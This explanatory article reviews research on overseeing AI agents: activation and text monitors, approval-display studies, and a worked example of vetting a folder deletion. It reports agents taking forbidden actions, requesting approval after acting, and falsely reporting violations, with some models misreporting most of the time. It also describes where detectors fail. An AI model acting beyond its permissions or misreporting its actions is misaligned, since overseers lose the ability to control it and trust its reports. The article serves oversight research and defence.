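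Much of this gap comes from differences between the models. One model, Muse, often made late requests, but about 70% of its reports were false whether or not it had made one. After accounting for the model and the kind of task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request, compared with nearly nine times in the raw figures. A late request is still a bad sign, so before answering any request, the overseer should check the log to see whether the action has already run. It is safer still if software holds the action and sends the request itself.

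### What a model's activations add

Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to predict violations and false reports from the models' internal activations. They compared this method with a text classifier trained on the same kind of runs and with a monitor model that read the agent's reasoning but had no such training. The table gives each method's ranking score, where guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector had to predict | Activations | Trained text classifier | Monitor model |
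|---|---|---|---|
| A violation, just after the agent read the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A violation, just before the tool call | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| A false report, under ordinary instructions | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| A false report, when the agent had instructions to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Activations had a slight advantage over text before the agent had written down a plan. They also did much better than the monitor model when the agent's reasoning was less informative. Just before the tool call, text worked as well as activations because the agent had already written its plan. Both text methods were slightly better than activations at telling a forbidden action from the same action when it was allowed.

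The main advantage of checking activations at that point is speed. The check took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 33 seconds for the monitor model. An overseer could run the activation check on every action and send only the suspicious ones to a slower monitor. The check requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through its developer's service usually don't have.

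The detector seems to pick up whether the agent believes it lacks permission, so it is much less useful when the agent is mistaken about its permissions. It didn't react when agents mistook planted instructions for the user's, until Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrated it on 29 tasks. It also didn't reduce violations by agents that had broken an airline's rules without checking them.

Catching a violation beforehand was more reliable than getting an honest report afterwards. Fayyazi and colleagues restarted runs just before a critical action and ran the detector on every tool call. At the first flag they adjusted the model's activations and had it try again, and at later flags they asked a simulated approver. For three of the models, the share of runs in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

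Asking an agent for a justification can be worthwhile even if the answer isn't useful. Shan and colleagues found that specific questions reduced unwanted behaviour, but the answers did not consistently give later reviewers extra evidence.

### Do explanations help people judge, or only make them agree?

*You Just Can't Go Around Killing People* (Menkes, Amir and Hallak, 2024) proposes explaining an agent's behaviour to a person who can take over from it, to help that person intervene neither too often nor too rarely. This works only if explanations make people more likely to accept good decisions than bad ones. In several experiments, however, explanations mostly made people agree more overall.

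In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they weren't more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

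*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised people's agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but didn't help them notice when the AI was wrong. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions. The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' study also matched the model's actual predictions. An agent with a reason to mislead could write more harmful explanations.

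*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of web-browsing agents, comes closer to the overseer's problem. The researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the usual list of steps, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the project's earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that overseers shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the review worked.

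Access to evidence seems more promising. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open two source documents. People used the documents more than any other information. Of those who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. People apparently sometimes rely on an explanation instead of checking. This did no measurable harm here, though, since people with and without explanations accepted wrong verdicts about equally often.

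*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval request should show. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with its history. Eighty people each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

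| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

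The instruction, log and statement of effect in the most informative displays came from trusted records, not from the agent's account. People became somewhat more cautious about all requests but much more cautious about unsafe ones, so they were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

If the company's reviewers did equally well on its 48 flagged calls a day, the fullest display would stop about 2.5 more harmful calls than a short description. It would also block about 2.4 more harmless ones and take 14 minutes longer, but at the company's costs it would still be easily worthwhile.

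The volunteers were unpaid and only 20 used each display, so the real benefit could be quite different. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the further gain from stating their combined effect could be due to chance. The statements in the study were always correct, but the monitor meant to produce them detected only 89% of violations in a separate test.

### What to demand

An overseer should ask for four things:

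- *The instruction the agent relied on.* The agent should quote it and say where it came from. The overseer can then check that the user really wrote it and that it covers this action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly recommends that tools distinguish between what an agent is technically allowed to do and what the user intended.
- *The expected effect.* The agent should say which files, people or sums of money the action will affect. "This will remove 14 branches, all created by this user" is something the overseer can test, but "this will tidy up the project" isn't.
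- *How to undo it.* A working backup reduces the loss *L* even if it says nothing about whether the action is right. Grossman makes a similar point about warranties. A seller who can't prove that a car is well made can still promise to pay if it breaks down.
- *Evidence the overseer can check independently.* The overseer should get it directly from the source. If the agent pastes a log into its answer, the overseer is still trusting the agent to have copied it faithfully.

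Asking for evidence doesn't guarantee an honest answer. Fayyazi and colleagues told agents that had broken a rule to divide their reports into what they had done, the tool results that supported it, any limitations and the next step. In one test, this reduced Muse's rate of false reports from 80% to 31% but raised that of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 16% to 42%. A general reminder to check the report against what the agent had done increased false reports. The overseer therefore has to check even well-organised answers.

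Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a test server. The agent proposes to delete a 300-gigabyte folder called "old-results". The overseer holds the command and asks for the four things.

| Question | The agent's answer | What the overseer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Which instruction are you relying on? | The user's message, "Free up some space on the test server" | The message is genuine but doesn't mention this folder |
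| What will the command change? | It will remove old test results that nobody uses | The folder is on a drive shared with two other teams, and one of their programs read it this morning |
| How would you undo it? | By restoring last night's backup | The nightly backup doesn't include the shared drive |
| What evidence can I check? | The files' dates, which are all over a year old | The dates are correct, but they show when the files last changed, not when anyone last used them |

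Each answer is plausible, and the agent may believe all of them. If the overseer only read the answers, the suspicion would fall from 5% to 4.2%. On the same assumptions, the failed checks raise it to about 49%. The overseer should refuse the command and suggest that the agent clear temporary files from the server's own disk instead. If the user still wants the folder gone, they can ask the other teams.

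Even if all four answers had checked out, the overseer shouldn't have treated them as four independent pieces of evidence, because an agent that has chosen the wrong folder may still answer accurately about that folder and have a good plan for restoring it. In that case the overseer needs to know whether this is the folder the user meant, and the user may be the only one who can say.

Any approval should cover only the exact command the overseer checked. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the system checks again if the details change after the review. The overseer can compare the effect the agent predicted with what the command did. After a few hundred approved commands, a record of these comparisons would show how far to trust the agent's predictions for each kind of action.
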